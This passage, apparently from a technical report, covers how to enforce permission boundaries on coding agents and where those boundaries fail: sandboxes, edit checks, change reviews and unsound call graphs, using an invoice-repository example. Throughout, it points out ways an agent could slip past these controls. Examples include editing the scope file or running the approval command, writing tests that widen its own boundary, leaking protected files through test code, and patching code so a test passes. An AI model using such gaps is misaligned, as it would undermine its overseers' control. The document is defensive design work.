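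The harness should allow the import because the repair requires it. A simple rule could allow new imports from the standard library and from modules the agent may already read. The harness should still check the imported name, because importing something called `round` would change what `round` means in `line_sum` without altering that function's text. Python also allows imports inside functions, so the harness has to apply the same rule there.

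**Code outside functions.** Constants and other module-level code can affect every function in the file. If `total` and `line_sum` both use a constant called `PLACES`, changing it from 2 to 3 changes how both behave. A cautious harness refuses such edits by default. It could allow one when every function that uses the constant is in the edit set, but it would also have to check for uses in other files.

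**Renamed functions.** If the agent renames `total` to `invoice_total`, matching by name shows one deleted function and one new one. The new name isn't in the edit set, so the harness refuses the edit. The harness could recognise the rename by comparing the bodies of the unmatched functions. GumTree, one of the tree-comparison algorithms that Kim and colleagues discuss, describes the difference between two syntax trees as insertions, deletions, updates and moves. Even a recognised rename would be unsafe here, because `post_invoice` in `api/routes.py` still calls the function by its old name and the agent may not edit that file. The harness should therefore refuse a rename unless the agent may also edit every caller.

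If the check compares syntax trees that leave out comments, the agent can add a misleading comment to a neighbouring function. If it compares text, a formatter that rearranges the whole file will trigger a refusal. The list of functions must keep duplicates, because a second `line_sum` later in the file would replace the first when Python loads it.

Parsing takes little time. CodeStruct's whole edit operation took a median of about 0.2 seconds, compared with 4 to 12 seconds for a model call. The check covers only text, so a new version of `total` can still affect other functions by changing a global variable they read. Files without functions, such as settings and database schemas, still need file-level permissions.

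### Operating-system sandboxes

When the agent runs a shell command, the harness can check how the command starts but not which files it opens later. An operating-system sandbox can restrict which files the command opens, because it also covers every process that the command starts. But the sandbox works with files, folders and network addresses, so it can't allow a process to change `total` while protecting `line_sum` if both are in the same file.

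The default limits are also much wider than a task boundary. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the working directory and read most of the machine, including credential files. They have no direct network connection, and no domains are approved by default. To apply the invoice boundary, the harness would have to add a list of forbidden paths for each task. It would also need matching permission rules, because Claude Code's file-reading tool can still read paths that the sandbox forbids.

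A sandbox offers no protection against commands that run outside it. Users can exempt certain commands, and Claude can ask to run a command without the sandbox unless a strict mode is on. On Windows, commands run without a sandbox unless the user works inside the Linux subsystem.

### Code that the tests run but the agent may not read

Suppose `test_total` checks an invoice with a seasonal discount. The test process has to load `plugins/seasonal.py`, which the boundary withholds from the agent. If the sandbox blocks the file, the test fails for a reason unrelated to rounding. If the sandbox allows the file and the plugin raises an error, Python's traceback normally quotes the failing line, so the agent sees that line in the test output.

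Roy ran into this conflict with a fluid flow simulator. It doesn't build without files describing materials and reactions, and some of these files contain unpublished work or licensed methods. The compiler has to read them, but the agent must not, because whatever the agent reads leaves the machine in its transcript.

None of the available mechanisms could express this rule. The container controls which account runs the agent and which folders it can see, the permission rules match commands and paths, and the sandbox matches paths. None of them can identify which program is reading a file, and in Roy's setup the compiler runs under the agent's account, as a process started from the agent's shell. Roy also classified, mostly by reasoning from the documentation, fifteen ways protected contents could reach the agent, and found that five were covered by neither the permission rules nor the sandbox.

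Roy's best available alternative is a broker, a separate service that runs the build for the agent. A second user account holds the protected files. The agent can ask the broker to build a particular version of its code but can't change the build instructions, and the broker filters the result before returning it. A result of only "passed" or "failed" gives the agent too little information to correct its work, but a compiler message may quote a protected line. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits, but doesn't use one. In Roy's own setup, the agent sees compiler messages, and Roy accepts the remaining risk of disclosure.

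Running tests risks disclosing more than compilation does, because code that the agent adds to `total` can read whatever the test process can read. Removing quoted lines from error reports would prevent accidental disclosure, but not disclosure by code that the agent wrote. If a file must stay confidential, it is safest to replace it with a harmless stand-in during the agent's tests and run the tests with the real file later, where the agent can't see the output.

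Most files outside a task boundary are merely irrelevant to the task. The harness can let the test process read the seasonal plugin while blocking the agent from editing it. A line from the plugin in an error report may even help the agent find the rounding error.

### Checking the finished change

The last chance to enforce the boundary is before someone accepts the change. Comparing the repository with its starting state shows every edit to tracked files, including those made by shell commands.

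floomhq's *agent-scope* makes this comparison by path, without a dependency graph. A person lists which files the agent may write, which are protected and which need approval. In the default strict mode, a change to any other file fails the check. The invoice boundary translates directly into this format:

```
scope:
  write:
    - "billing/invoice.py"
    - "tests/test_invoice.py"
  approval_required:
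    - "billing/tax.py"
    - "billing/rates.py"
    - "billing/discount.py"
```

Unlike Ctxo and CALM, agent-scope forbids edits outright, and looking up a file's callers doesn't make the file editable. But it enforces this only when its check runs. floomhq provides one version of the check that blocks a commit on the developer's machine and another that runs on a server for each pull request, which is harder to skip. Because agent-scope grants approval through a command, the harness also has to stop the agent from running that command or editing the scope file.

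CodeClone's final check compares the change with the files the agent declared. The agent supplies either its own list of changed files or a reference to a Git comparison. The Git comparison is safer because an agent can leave a file off its own list. According to CodeClone's *Workflow*, undeclared changes that the tool can't attribute to anyone don't block acceptance, and CodeClone may just report them as external changes. A strict mode also blocks acceptance when the agent's own changes fall outside its declaration. Even then, according to CodeClone's *Finish controlled change*, an accepted change may still have made the code's structure worse.

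The function-level check can also run at this point, on all the changed files together, so it can recognise a function that the agent moved between files. When the harness checks each file separately, the move looks like an unrelated deletion and addition. The check can't detect which files the agent read or what a command did outside the repository, such as sending a file to a server.

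## Calls that static analysis does not see

The static closure of `total` contains six functions in five files, but the running program can reach nine functions in eight files. The closure lacks the two plugins' `apply` functions and `load_customer`, which the loyalty plugin calls.

A missed call is one that can occur at run time but has no edge in the static call graph. The plugin call on line 3 of `total` is an unresolved call site, where the analysis detects a call but can't determine which function it reaches. A tool can list such sites. Other missed calls are harder to notice because nothing in the source looks like a call.

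### Calls with a limited set of targets

Dynamic dispatch makes a call uncertain but usually leaves a short list of possible targets. Suppose the discounts were classes instead of plugins:

```
class Discount:
    def apply(self, s): return 0
class Loyalty(Discount):
    def apply(self, s): return s * 0.05
class Seasonal(Discount):
    def apply(self, s): return 10 if s > 100 else 0

def reduce(s, d: Discount):
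    return s - d.apply(s)
```

The call in `reduce` can run any of the three methods, depending on the type of `d`. Class hierarchy analysis covers all of them if its input includes every subclass and `d` is a `Discount`, which Python doesn't enforce. Even with 40 subclasses, the extra edges would lead only to discounts and their dependencies.

Tools that match methods by name also add edges for calls the program never makes. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) tested Joern, an open-source code-analysis tool, on a small program in which two classes have a `notify` method. The program passes an object of only one class, but Joern connected the `notify` call to both methods.

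Indirect calls go through a variable, function pointer or callback instead of a fixed name. The terminal recorder asciinema uses them to choose a subcommand:

```
parser.set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)
# later, after reading the user's input
command = args.cmd(args)
command.execute()
```

The first line stores a class, and the last two create an object of that class and run it. Joern drew no edge from the start of the program to the `execute` method of `RecordCommand`, so much of the recording code appeared unreachable. A better analysis could find this edge, because the source names all five subcommand classes. Similarly, for function pointers in C, an analysis can fall back on treating every function whose address the program stores as a possible target.

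When a program uses a callback, a library often makes the call. For example, `Thread(target=send_report).start()` hands `send_report` to Python's thread library, which calls it later. A tool that leaves libraries out of its graph never analyses the code that makes this call, so it misses the edge unless its developers have described the library's behaviour by hand.

Some calls in Python have no call syntax at all:

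```
with Recording(path) as r:    # runs __enter__ and later __exit__
    print(r.duration)         # may run a method
```

The `with` statement runs two methods of `Recording`. Reading `r.duration` also runs a method if the class defines `duration` as a property. Joern missed both kinds of call in Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski's tests. Python defines when these methods run, so a tool could add the missing edges once it knew the object's class.

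### Code that the program finds by name

Reflection means looking up code by name, or loading it, while the program runs. The plugin loader in the invoice repository could look like this:

```
def get_discount(promo):
    plugin = import_module(promo)    # e.g. "plugins.seasonal"
    return plugin.apply
```

The value of `promo` arrives with the invoice, so it doesn't appear in the source. Without information about this value, the analysis has to assume that `get_discount` may load any file and run its top-level code. The sound closure of `total` is therefore all 11 files in the repository and every installed library. Nine of the 11 files have no `apply` function, so loading one would end in an error, but only after its top-level code had run.

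An analysis can thus cover dynamic dispatch soundly with a list of methods, but to cover reflection on an unknown string it must admit almost everything. Knowing part of the string helps. If the code loaded `"plugins." + promo`, an analysis that tracked strings could limit the choice to the plugins folder, and the closure would contain the correct eight files.

Tools can fail even when the source contains the whole name. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, give a Java example that works like this:

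```
String name = "Seasonal";
Object plugin = Class.forName(name).newInstance();
((Seasonal) plugin).apply(order);
```

A person reading the code can see which class the program loads, but OPAL, a framework for analysing Java, misses the call because the class name reaches `Class.forName` through a variable. This happens even with full reflection support, and OPAL gives the user no warning.

*Judge* (Reif et al., 2019) compared four Java analysis frameworks and found the same choice between too few methods and too many in a real program. Xalan, which transforms XML documents, has a helper function that receives a class name and loads that class. OPAL didn't resolve the name, and its call graph contained only 49 of Xalan's 16,389 methods. Soot, another framework, assumed that the helper could create an object of any available class. When both frameworks used rapid type analysis, Soot's graph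 contained 58,560 methods from Xalan and the Java libraries, while OPAL's contained 6,834. Much of the difference comes from how the two frameworks treat this helper.

Running text as code raises a similar problem:

```
t = eval(settings["formula"])    # e.g. "half_up(t)"
```

With this setting, the function containing the line calls `half_up`, but the graph has no such edge. A different setting could make it call almost any function, so a sound analysis again has to include almost every function as a possible target. Some programs also generate functions or classes while they run, and these aren't in the source. After Reif and colleagues had corrected OPAL's graph for Xalan by hand, it still lacked 77 of the 198 methods that a tool had recorded as targets of reflective calls. All 77 were related to code generated at run time.

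Frameworks often call a program's functions instead of the other way round:

```
@app.post("/invoices")
def post_invoice(request):
    return total(request.lines, request.promo, request.region)
```

The web framework calls `post_invoice` when a request arrives, and pytest finds `test_total` by its name and runs it. Nothing in the repository calls either function, so a search for their callers would find none.

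Dependency injection moves the choice of an object into a framework's configuration. Suppose an invoicing class receives its rounding rule this way:

```
class Invoicing:
    def __init__(self, rule: RoundingRule):
        self.rule = rule
    def finish(self, t):
        return self.rule.apply(t)
```

The framework supplies a `HalfEven` object because a settings file names that class, so `finish` calls `HalfEven.apply`, but the Python source doesn't show this. If every possible rule is a class in the repository, the analysis can include all of them, as it does for dynamic dispatch. If the settings file can name any class, the problem is the same as for `get_discount`.

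Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found a real example of a framework call in oauthenticator, a Python login package. One of its classes contains only private methods, which the traitlets library runs when the program reads an attribute before setting it. Their search of Joern's graph marked the class as unreachable, although it contained the code behind a known vulnerability.

### Calls that leave the analysed code

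Python and Java programs can call native code, which developers usually write in C or C++:

```
rows = fastcsv.read(path, on_row)    # fastcsv is written in C
```

If the C code calls `on_row` for each line of the file, a Python analysis has no edge to that function. The analysis may also not know the type of the objects in `rows`, so it may find no target when the program calls a method on one of them. The analysis could assume that the C code calls every function it receives, but it would still miss any Python function that native code looks up by name.

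Calls between services leave the program altogether:

```
requests.post(LEDGER_URL + "/entries", json={"amount": t})
```

The function that handles this request may be in another repository and another language. A tool with access to both repositories could match `/entries` to its handler, but whoever deploys the program chooses where the request goes by setting `LEDGER_URL`. A boundary for one repository couldn't give the agent access to the handler anyway. The risk is that the agent changes the meaning of `amount` without knowing that another service relies on it.

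### Why no analysis can be exact

Even without any of these mechanisms, no algorithm can compute the exact call graph of every program. Consider this function:

```
def check(x):
    search(x)
    report(x)
```

Suppose `search` never raises an error. Then `check` calls `report` only if `search` finishes. An exact analysis would have to decide, for any code that `search` might contain, whether that code ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. Any analysis that always finishes must therefore, for some programs, include a call that can't happen or miss one that can. The halting problem also prevents a tool from always finding the smallest slice.

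The proof still allows a sound analysis, since a graph with every possible edge is sound. An analysis can also be exact for particular programs, or for simple calls such as the one from `apply_tax` to `rate_for`. Practical tools miss calls mostly because of engineering decisions.

Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't deliberately make unsound choices. Most tools cover ordinary features such as branches and method calls soundly but omit some behaviour of features that are hard to analyse. For example, a tool may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out beforehand what text `eval` will run. The paper introduced the word "soundy" for an analysis that is mostly sound, with specific and well-identified exceptions.

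Static analysis tools for Java usually do not fully model reflection, dynamic loading and native code. Many tools for C and C++ ignore certain pointer casts, as well as `setjmp` and `longjmp`, which let a program jump out of one function and back into another. Tools for JavaScript often leave out `eval`, the `with` construct and properties whose names the program computes. Most large programs use some of these features. Modelling all of them soundly would usually add so many false calls that the analysis would be imprecise and too slow.

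Livshits and colleagues argue that many uses can tolerate this unsoundness, including code editors, bug finders and security analyses. The argument is weaker for an enforced permission boundary, because the agent can't open a file that the analysis missed.

Users can at least learn from the published exceptions when not to rely on a result. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) use a language model to guess how data flows through Go functions, then check the guesses with an algorithm. They proved the guesses sound for 93% of the methods covered, assuming the code uses no reflection or unsafe memory operations. A boundary tool could likewise state its assumptions and check whether the repository breaks them.

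### How researchers measure the losses

To find missed calls, researchers usually run a program, record its calls and look for them in the static graph. Recall is the share of recorded calls that the graph contains. *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (2026) uses this measure for Android apps. Recall doesn't account for calls that the recorded runs never made. False edges don't lower it, so a graph with every possible edge would score 100%.

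The result also depends on what the researchers count. Suppose a developer runs `total` with both discount schemes. The program makes eight distinct calls, and the static graph has six of them, missing the two from `total` to the plugins. Three reasonable measures give different results:

| What counts | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| calls between two functions | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| functions reachable from `total` | 6 of 9 | 67% |
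| places in the code that make a call, averaged | 6 of 7 | 86% |

Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022) used three similar measures for JavaScript in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*. They tested ACG, an algorithm whose developers had reported recall typically above 80%, averaged over the places that make calls. That kind of average is the most favourable measure in the invoice example.

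The cautious version of ACG missed 15,060 calls that occurred when the test programs ran. To find out why, Chakraborty and colleagues traced each missed function's path through the program to the place that called it, and looked for steps that the analysis had missed. The main causes varied between programs. Some missed calls also resulted from other missed calls, because an analysis that misses a call may also fail to track a function passed through it.

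### Results for Java and Android

*On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, 2020) compares the static call graphs of 31 Java programs with the methods that ran under the projects' own tests and automatically generated tests. In the median program, the graph contained 88.4% of the methods that ran. Support for reflection and similar features raised the median to 93.5%, but this slower analysis finished within six hours for only 20 of the programs.

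Most of the losses came from objects that native methods had created or returned and from methods that the Java virtual machine called by itself, rather than from reflective calls. On average, only about a fifth of the missed methods belonged to the application or its third-party libraries. The rest were in Java's own libraries, which a boundary for the repository doesn't cover. The 88.4% figure may therefore understate recall for the files a boundary covers, although a missed call inside a library can also hide application code.

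Reif and colleagues' result for Xalan was much worse. OPAL's original graph contained only 30% of the methods that ran when they tested the program on sample input. A graph can lose this much because when it misses a call, it may also lose everything reachable only through that call. In the most extreme cases, unresolved reflection can leave a Java call graph empty, according to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski's summary of *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024).

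Recall also depends heavily on the tool. *Tai-e* (2022) compares four tools on the same Java programs:

| Tool | Methods found | Calls found |
|---|---|---|
| Tai-e | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| Qilin | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Spark | 81.3% | 73.2% |
| Doop | 78.1% | 68.4% |

Tai-e's own developers made this comparison. They explain its lead only tentatively, but they did find cases where it handled reflection better. All four tools found a larger share of methods than of calls, so reported recall will tend to be higher in studies that count methods.

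Rafieian and colleagues ran three frameworks on the same 25 Java programs, with all the options that reduce missed calls turned on. They counted only calls made by application or third-party code, and excluded methods that the Java virtual machine runs by itself. WALA missed 223 calls, OPAL 448 and Soot 548. A boundary based on Soot's analysis could therefore leave out more than twice as many calls as one based on WALA's.

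Adding information from one run to a static analysis doesn't always recover all the calls it misses. *Heaps Don't Lie* (2019) tested a tool that records the reflective calls in a run and passes them to the static analysis. When the tool recorded a run with small input, the resulting graph still missed more than 20% of the calls in a run with the default input.

Static analysis misses more in Android apps. *Call graph soundness in Android static analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods that ran in 1,000 apps with the results of 13 static tools. Even the tools that used class hierarchy analysis, which should err toward including too many methods, found only 21% to 67% of the methods that ran.

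This is the fairest comparison with the Java study, because both studies count methods and use recorded runs. The gap fits the fact that Android calls many of an app's functions directly. But the studies used different tools and exercised the programs differently, so the operating system may not explain the whole gap.

### Python call graphs checked against execution

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski studied how often a program runs functions that its graph indicates it can't reach, a question closer to the purpose of a permission boundary. They tested asciinema and Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains. They started from each program's entry points, followed the edges in Joern's graph and listed the functions they couldn't reach. Then they ran the programs and recorded which of these functions executed.

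| | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the program | 134 | 98 |
| Unreachable in the graph | 123 | 24 |
| Unreachable in the graph, but ran | 113 | 19 |

In asciinema, the closure of the entry points contained only 11 functions, but 124 ran. The project's own integration script alone ran 86 of the functions marked unreachable. Joern's latest release still marked the same functions unreachable. The true number of errors may be higher, because functions that didn't run in these tests may run with other input.

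A few missed calls accounted for many of the unreachable functions. Adding four edges to the graph made 50 of asciinema's 113 functions reachable. Three of these edges restored the subcommand calls shown earlier, and the fourth led to a function that another function receives as a default argument. In Sublist3r, adding one edge made 11 of the 19 functions reachable. Reaching every function that ran required adding 50 edges in asciinema and seven in Sublist3r.

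Of the 73 calls missing from asciinema's graph, 36 ran a method that the code did not explicitly call, mostly through `with` statements and property reads. In another 26, the target depended on a value, such as a stored class or an object of unknown type. Some gaps had more trivial causes, such as the capitalization of a class name. Joern connected all seven observed constructor calls for classes with capitalized names but missed nine of the 11 for classes with lower-case names.

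These results don't give an error rate for Python in general. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose two small programs for which Joern's graph disagreed with a hand-built one, so they could expect errors. They also wrote some of the test runs after seeing which functions Joern had missed. But the integration script came from the project itself, and its result alone shows that Joern's graph would be unusable as a boundary for asciinema.

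The hand-built graphs were also incomplete. Their creators had spent an average of ten hours on each project, but the graph for Sublist3r lacked 21 of the 87 direct calls observed at run time. All 21 reached a subclass's version of a method through ordinary dynamic dispatch. A boundary checked only against a graph that a developer drew may therefore omit the same calls as the graph.

Broader studies of Python also find large gaps. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite two results for PyCG, the call-graph tool that couldn't finish analysing applications together with their libraries. It found about 70% of the calls in hand-built graphs, but only 49% of those recorded in 39 running projects. The lower figure is mostly due to calls on built-in types such as lists. PyCG doesn't model these types, and calls on them hardly matter to a boundary around a project's own files. The 49% isn't directly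 comparable with the 88.4% for Java, because one figure counts calls and the other counts methods.

### Finding missed calls by comparing analyses

Recorded runs aren't always available. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) looks for errors by comparing static analyses of the same program. Rapid type analysis, for example, should only remove edges from the call graph that class hierarchy analysis produces. If it reports an edge that class hierarchy analysis doesn't, either rapid type analysis has added a false call or class hierarchy analysis has missed a real one.

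Lambdas, which are small functions without names, often reveal such errors. In this Java example, `task.run()` leads to `save()`:

```
Runnable task = () -> save();
task.run();
```

In a similar program, Soot's class hierarchy analysis missed the call inside the lambda, but WALA's rapid type analysis found it. The same can happen within a single framework. In SootUp, Soot's successor, rapid type analysis found calls in lambdas that class hierarchy analysis had missed, although the two call graphs shared 95.8% of their edges.

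Zhong and colleagues compared the call graphs that four frameworks produced for more than 125 Java programs. Soot and WALA both offer rapid type analysis, but only 21.1% of the calls found by either were found by both. About 45% of the discrepancies in the study involved code that Java runs when it first loads a class, which Soot includes and WALA often omits. Lambdas and related features accounted for roughly 30%, and reflection for 15%.

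A tool's settings also affect which calls it finds. In WALA, an option meant to make the call graph more precise also turned on extra handling of reflection, so it added calls as well as removing them. On average, the graphs built with this option shared only 39.1% of their edges with the default graphs. Sui and colleagues, by contrast, found that greater precision hardly changed recall in Doop. A project that computes boundaries should therefore test its exact tool and settings, because results for one implementation of an algorithm may not apply to another.

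Most of the programs in Zhong and colleagues' benchmark are small tests of particular language features, so disagreements are probably less frequent in ordinary code. A disagreement also doesn't show which graph is right. More seriously, the method finds nothing when both analyses miss the same call. Neither class hierarchy analysis nor rapid type analysis could determine which plugin `get_discount` loads, so their graphs would match and the missing files would go unnoticed.

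### Two ways a missed call affects a boundary

If static analysis misses a call, the harness can block access to code that the task needs. Suppose the rounding error is in the seasonal plugin, which rounds its discount to a whole number. The agent notices that only invoices with a seasonal discount are wrong and traces the error to the value of `d` in `total`. It asks to read `plugins/seasonal.py`, but the harness denies the request because the file isn't in the closure. The agent can report that it is stuck, or it can add a correction for seasonal invoices to `total`. The correction might make the test pass, but the plugin would still return the wrong discount to any other code that used it.

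A missed call can also let a permitted edit change what happens outside the boundary. Suppose the error is in `total` after all, and the agent decides to work in whole cents:

```
s = round(line_sum(lines) * 100)        # whole cents
d = get_discount(promo)(s)
t = apply_tax((s - d) / 100, region)
```

The agent has read `apply_tax`, so it converts the amount back before calling that function. It hasn't read the plugins, which still expect ordinary amounts. The seasonal plugin takes 10 off any order over 100. An order of 150.00 now reaches it as 15,000, and the 10 it returns is treated as ten cents, so the customer pays 149.90 before tax instead of 140.00.

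If `test_total` uses the loyalty scheme, the test still passes, because a 5% discount is the same in either unit. The harness also accepts the edit, since `total` is the only function that changed.

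## Repairing and widening a boundary that is incomplete

Both failures in the invoice example come from one unresolved call, the plugin call in `total`. A project can close such a gap by changing the analysis or the code. A harness can also limit the damage at run time or let the agent request the missing access. Most of these remedies either widen the agent's access or make more work for people.

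### Adding the missing edges

The most direct remedy is to add edges for the calls that the analysis can't resolve:

1. Compute the closure of the target.
2. List the unresolved call sites in it.
3. For each site, add an edge to every function the call could reach.
4. Compute the closure again, and repeat if it contains new unresolved sites.

For `total`, step 1 gives six functions in five files, and step 2 finds the plugin call. In the source, `get_discount` returns a function named `apply`, so step 3 adds edges to the two functions with that name. The loyalty plugin calls `load_customer`, which brings the closure to the correct nine functions in eight files. No unresolved sites remain, so the procedure stops.

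The result depends on which functions count as possible targets. In a larger repository, matching by name could include dozens of unrelated functions named `apply`. It also misses the top-level code of other files that `import_module` might load, so the result is still not fully sound.

The harness can run the project's tests, record the calls and add them to the graph as edges that are certain to be real. A few edges can repair a lot, as they did for asciinema. But a recording misses any call that the tests don't make, so Rafieian and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. The harness should record the calls before the agent starts work, because otherwise the agent could write a test that calls any function and so add that function to its own boundary.

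A developer who knows the code can instead write down what the analysis can't infer, for example that `get_discount` loads files only from the `plugins` folder. This annotation also covers plugins added to that folder later. It becomes wrong if the program starts loading plugins from elsewhere, and people may not notice. Analysis tools already use similar descriptions for library code. WALA, one of the Java frameworks, has a file that describes native methods, and WALA can miss calls when a program uses a native method that isn't in the file.

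| Treatment of the plugin call | Files in the closure of `total` | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| add no edge | 5 | misses three files |
| record a test with the seasonal scheme | 6 | misses the loyalty plugin and the customer file |
| record a test with the loyalty scheme | 7 | misses the seasonal plugin |
| record tests with both schemes | 8 | someone has to write both tests |
| add every function named `apply` | 8 | adds unrelated functions in a larger repository |
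| annotate the loader | 8 | someone has to keep the annotation correct |
| assume that any file can load | 11, plus libraries | excludes nothing |

With the two direct callers included, the corrected boundary lets the agent read all 11 files except `admin/export.py`. In a repository this small, a correct limit on reading excludes almost nothing. The limit on editing is still useful because the agent can edit only two files without asking. The number it may edit after asking rises from three to six, because both plugins and the customer record can affect the discount.

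### Marking the graph as incomplete

This procedure works only if the tool reports the calls it cannot resolve, and many tools do not. Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, which adds the missing warnings to existing tools. It compares a program's static graph with its recorded calls and asks an agent to explain each call missing from the graph. The agent must identify both the pattern in the program that caused the problem and the place in the tool's source code that failed to handle it.

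CGRizz accepts the explanation only if three checks pass. Instrumentation added to the running program must detect the pattern, a small test program must reproduce the missed call, and a warning inserted at the suspected place in the tool must appear when the tool analyses that test program. The warning then stays in the tool, so when the tool analyses a new program with the same pattern, it can report the problem without anyone running that program.

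In tests with WALA, OPAL and Soot, the agent explained 151 of 1,459 missed calls directly, and the researchers confirmed each explanation by hand. CGRizz matched another 1,227 calls to those explanations, and 86 of the 100 matches sampled were correct. On eight new programs, the modified tools warned of 5 of the 6 known causes for WALA, 9 of 12 for Soot and 9 of 11 for OPAL. The training programs have to be realistic, because causes found in small test programs matched only 2.9% of the missed calls in real ones.

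The warnings therefore reveal most causes of missed calls but not all. Rafieian and colleagues didn't calculate a false alarm rate, because a warning with no matching recorded call may still point to a real call that didn't happen in the run. Some warnings also appear in too many situations, such as whenever the analysis has no information about an object. A harness that asked a person about every warning might interrupt them often.

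The harness could instead save the warnings until the agent requests a file outside the boundary. If the agent asks to read `plugins/seasonal.py`, for example, the harness can use the warning to tell the user that `total` calls an unidentified plugin and that this file may contain it. Without that explanation, the request would look like overreach.

### Forbidding the features that defeat analysis

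A project can also keep unresolved calls out of its code by restricting the language. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act by writing Scala code instead of making tool calls. The compiler checks each whole piece of code against the surrounding program before any of it runs. With the relevant checks turned on, the code can use a file or network connection only if the surrounding program has made it available.

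Checking a whole piece of code before running it prevents half-finished actions. In one example, the agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. Its code subtracts the 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that finds such errors only at run time, the code would already have subtracted the 50 when the error appeared.

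Code can escape these checks through reflection or by starting an external process. Zhao and colleagues recommend running agents under Scala's safe mode, a compiler setting that forbids both. Without it, they write, the agent's code "must be treated as ordinary untrusted code".

Agents may complete fewer tasks when they write checked code instead of making tool calls. On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, although the paper describes the results as "on par". The comparison covers the whole change from tool calls to typed code, so it doesn't show the effect of safe mode alone.

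LACUNA restricts new code, but the invoice repository already contains a reflective call. A harness could apply a similar rule to the agent's edits and refuse any that add `import_module` or `eval`. This would stop the agent from adding more unresolved calls but leave the existing plugin loader unchanged. A simple text check would also be easy to evade, because a Python program can call the same function under another name.

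### Rewriting reflective calls

The existing loader could become an ordinary table:

```
from plugins import loyalty, seasonal

SCHEMES = {
    "plugins.loyalty": loyalty.apply,
    "plugins.seasonal": seasonal.apply,
}

def get_discount(promo):
    return SCHEMES[promo]
```

Both functions now appear by name in the source, so an analysis that tracks functions through dictionaries can find the correct eight files. But a developer has to edit the table for every new plugin, and a company could no longer add one by copying a file into the folder. This rewrite isn't part of the rounding repair, so someone should approve it as a separate change before the harness computes the boundary.

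Rafieian and colleagues tested whether a coding agent can make such changes. They selected 47 missed calls in Java applications, gave the agent CGRizz's report on each, and told it to remove the pattern without changing what the program did. A separate agent then wrote tests for the changed code and anything it affected. A rewrite counted as successful if the program passed these tests and the missed call no longer appeared when the researchers compared the static graph with the recorded calls.

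The agent succeeded in 30 of the 47 cases (64%). The paper describes three of these successes:

- In a program that opens web connections, Java's library chose the connection class by name at run time. The agent created an object of the specific class instead, and Soot found 31 more calls.
- Another program used reflection to read a field holding a cache. The agent replaced this with a call to the ordinary method `getCache`, and WALA found four more calls.
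- A third program called `EnumSet.allOf` to get every type of message. The agent listed the types in an array, and OPAL found four more calls.

The large gain in the web program may be unusual, since the cases described were hand-picked. The 17 failures involved either library functions that the agent couldn't safely replace or behaviour that static analysis can't determine.

The tests also show only that the programs worked when the tests were run. If a developer later adds a message type, the new array won't include it automatically, as `EnumSet.allOf` would have. Similarly, the web program now depends on always needing the kind of connection the agent chose. A person should review these assumptions, especially because an agent wrote both the rewrite and the tests.

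### Combining code analysis with run-time checks

Static analysis can find that a function writes files, but often not which files, because the path may be known only at run time. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines code analysis with small sandboxes to solve this problem. It covers the tools that agents call, such as a `write_file` tool that also secretly sends usage data to a server.

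The analysis lists each tool's effects, such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer then puts a wrapper around each operation that has an effect. At run time, the wrapper receives the user's policy for that call and can, for example, block writes outside the workspace. A second analysis verifies that the code contains no unwrapped effects and can't alter the policy before it reaches the wrapper.

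Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one harmful version, the agent publishes a project that contains a secret API key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| one sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

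Six cases built to illustrate the problem can't establish how well the method works in general, but they show why it needs both parts. The analysis alone blocked a legitimate write because it couldn't determine where the write would go. The single sandbox had one fixed policy, so it couldn't distinguish publishing a harmless settings file from publishing a secret key.

With this approach, the harness for the invoice repository wouldn't need to know which plugin `get_discount` loads if every plugin opened files only through a wrapper. But the analysis would still have to examine every plugin to verify this, and if it missed a call, it could also miss an unwrapped write. Adam and colleagues built their prototype for tools written in Rust, and they expect sound analysis to be much harder in Python and JavaScript.

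### Checking dependencies again before an effect

Even a complete set of dependencies can go out of date between the user's approval and the agent's action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, give the example of a skill that pays an invoice with the help of a second skill. After the user approves the payment, the second skill updates itself, and its new version changes the recipient, although the approved skill's own files have not changed.

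The ClosureBound system finds everything a skill depends on, including packages, tools and online services, and computes one hash of the whole graph. The user's permission applies only to that hash. Just before an effect becomes permanent, ClosureBound finds the dependencies again and compares the hashes. If a dependency has changed, the skill needs new permission. If ClosureBound can't identify a dependency, it refuses the action.

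Zhu and Wang wrote 32 unsafe test cases. A simpler version that checked the dependencies only when the skill loaded allowed 20 of them, a version that checked only the final effect allowed 16, and the full system allowed none. The full system also decided all eight harmless cases correctly. These results confirm that the program follows its design, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle real attacks, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and the program together.

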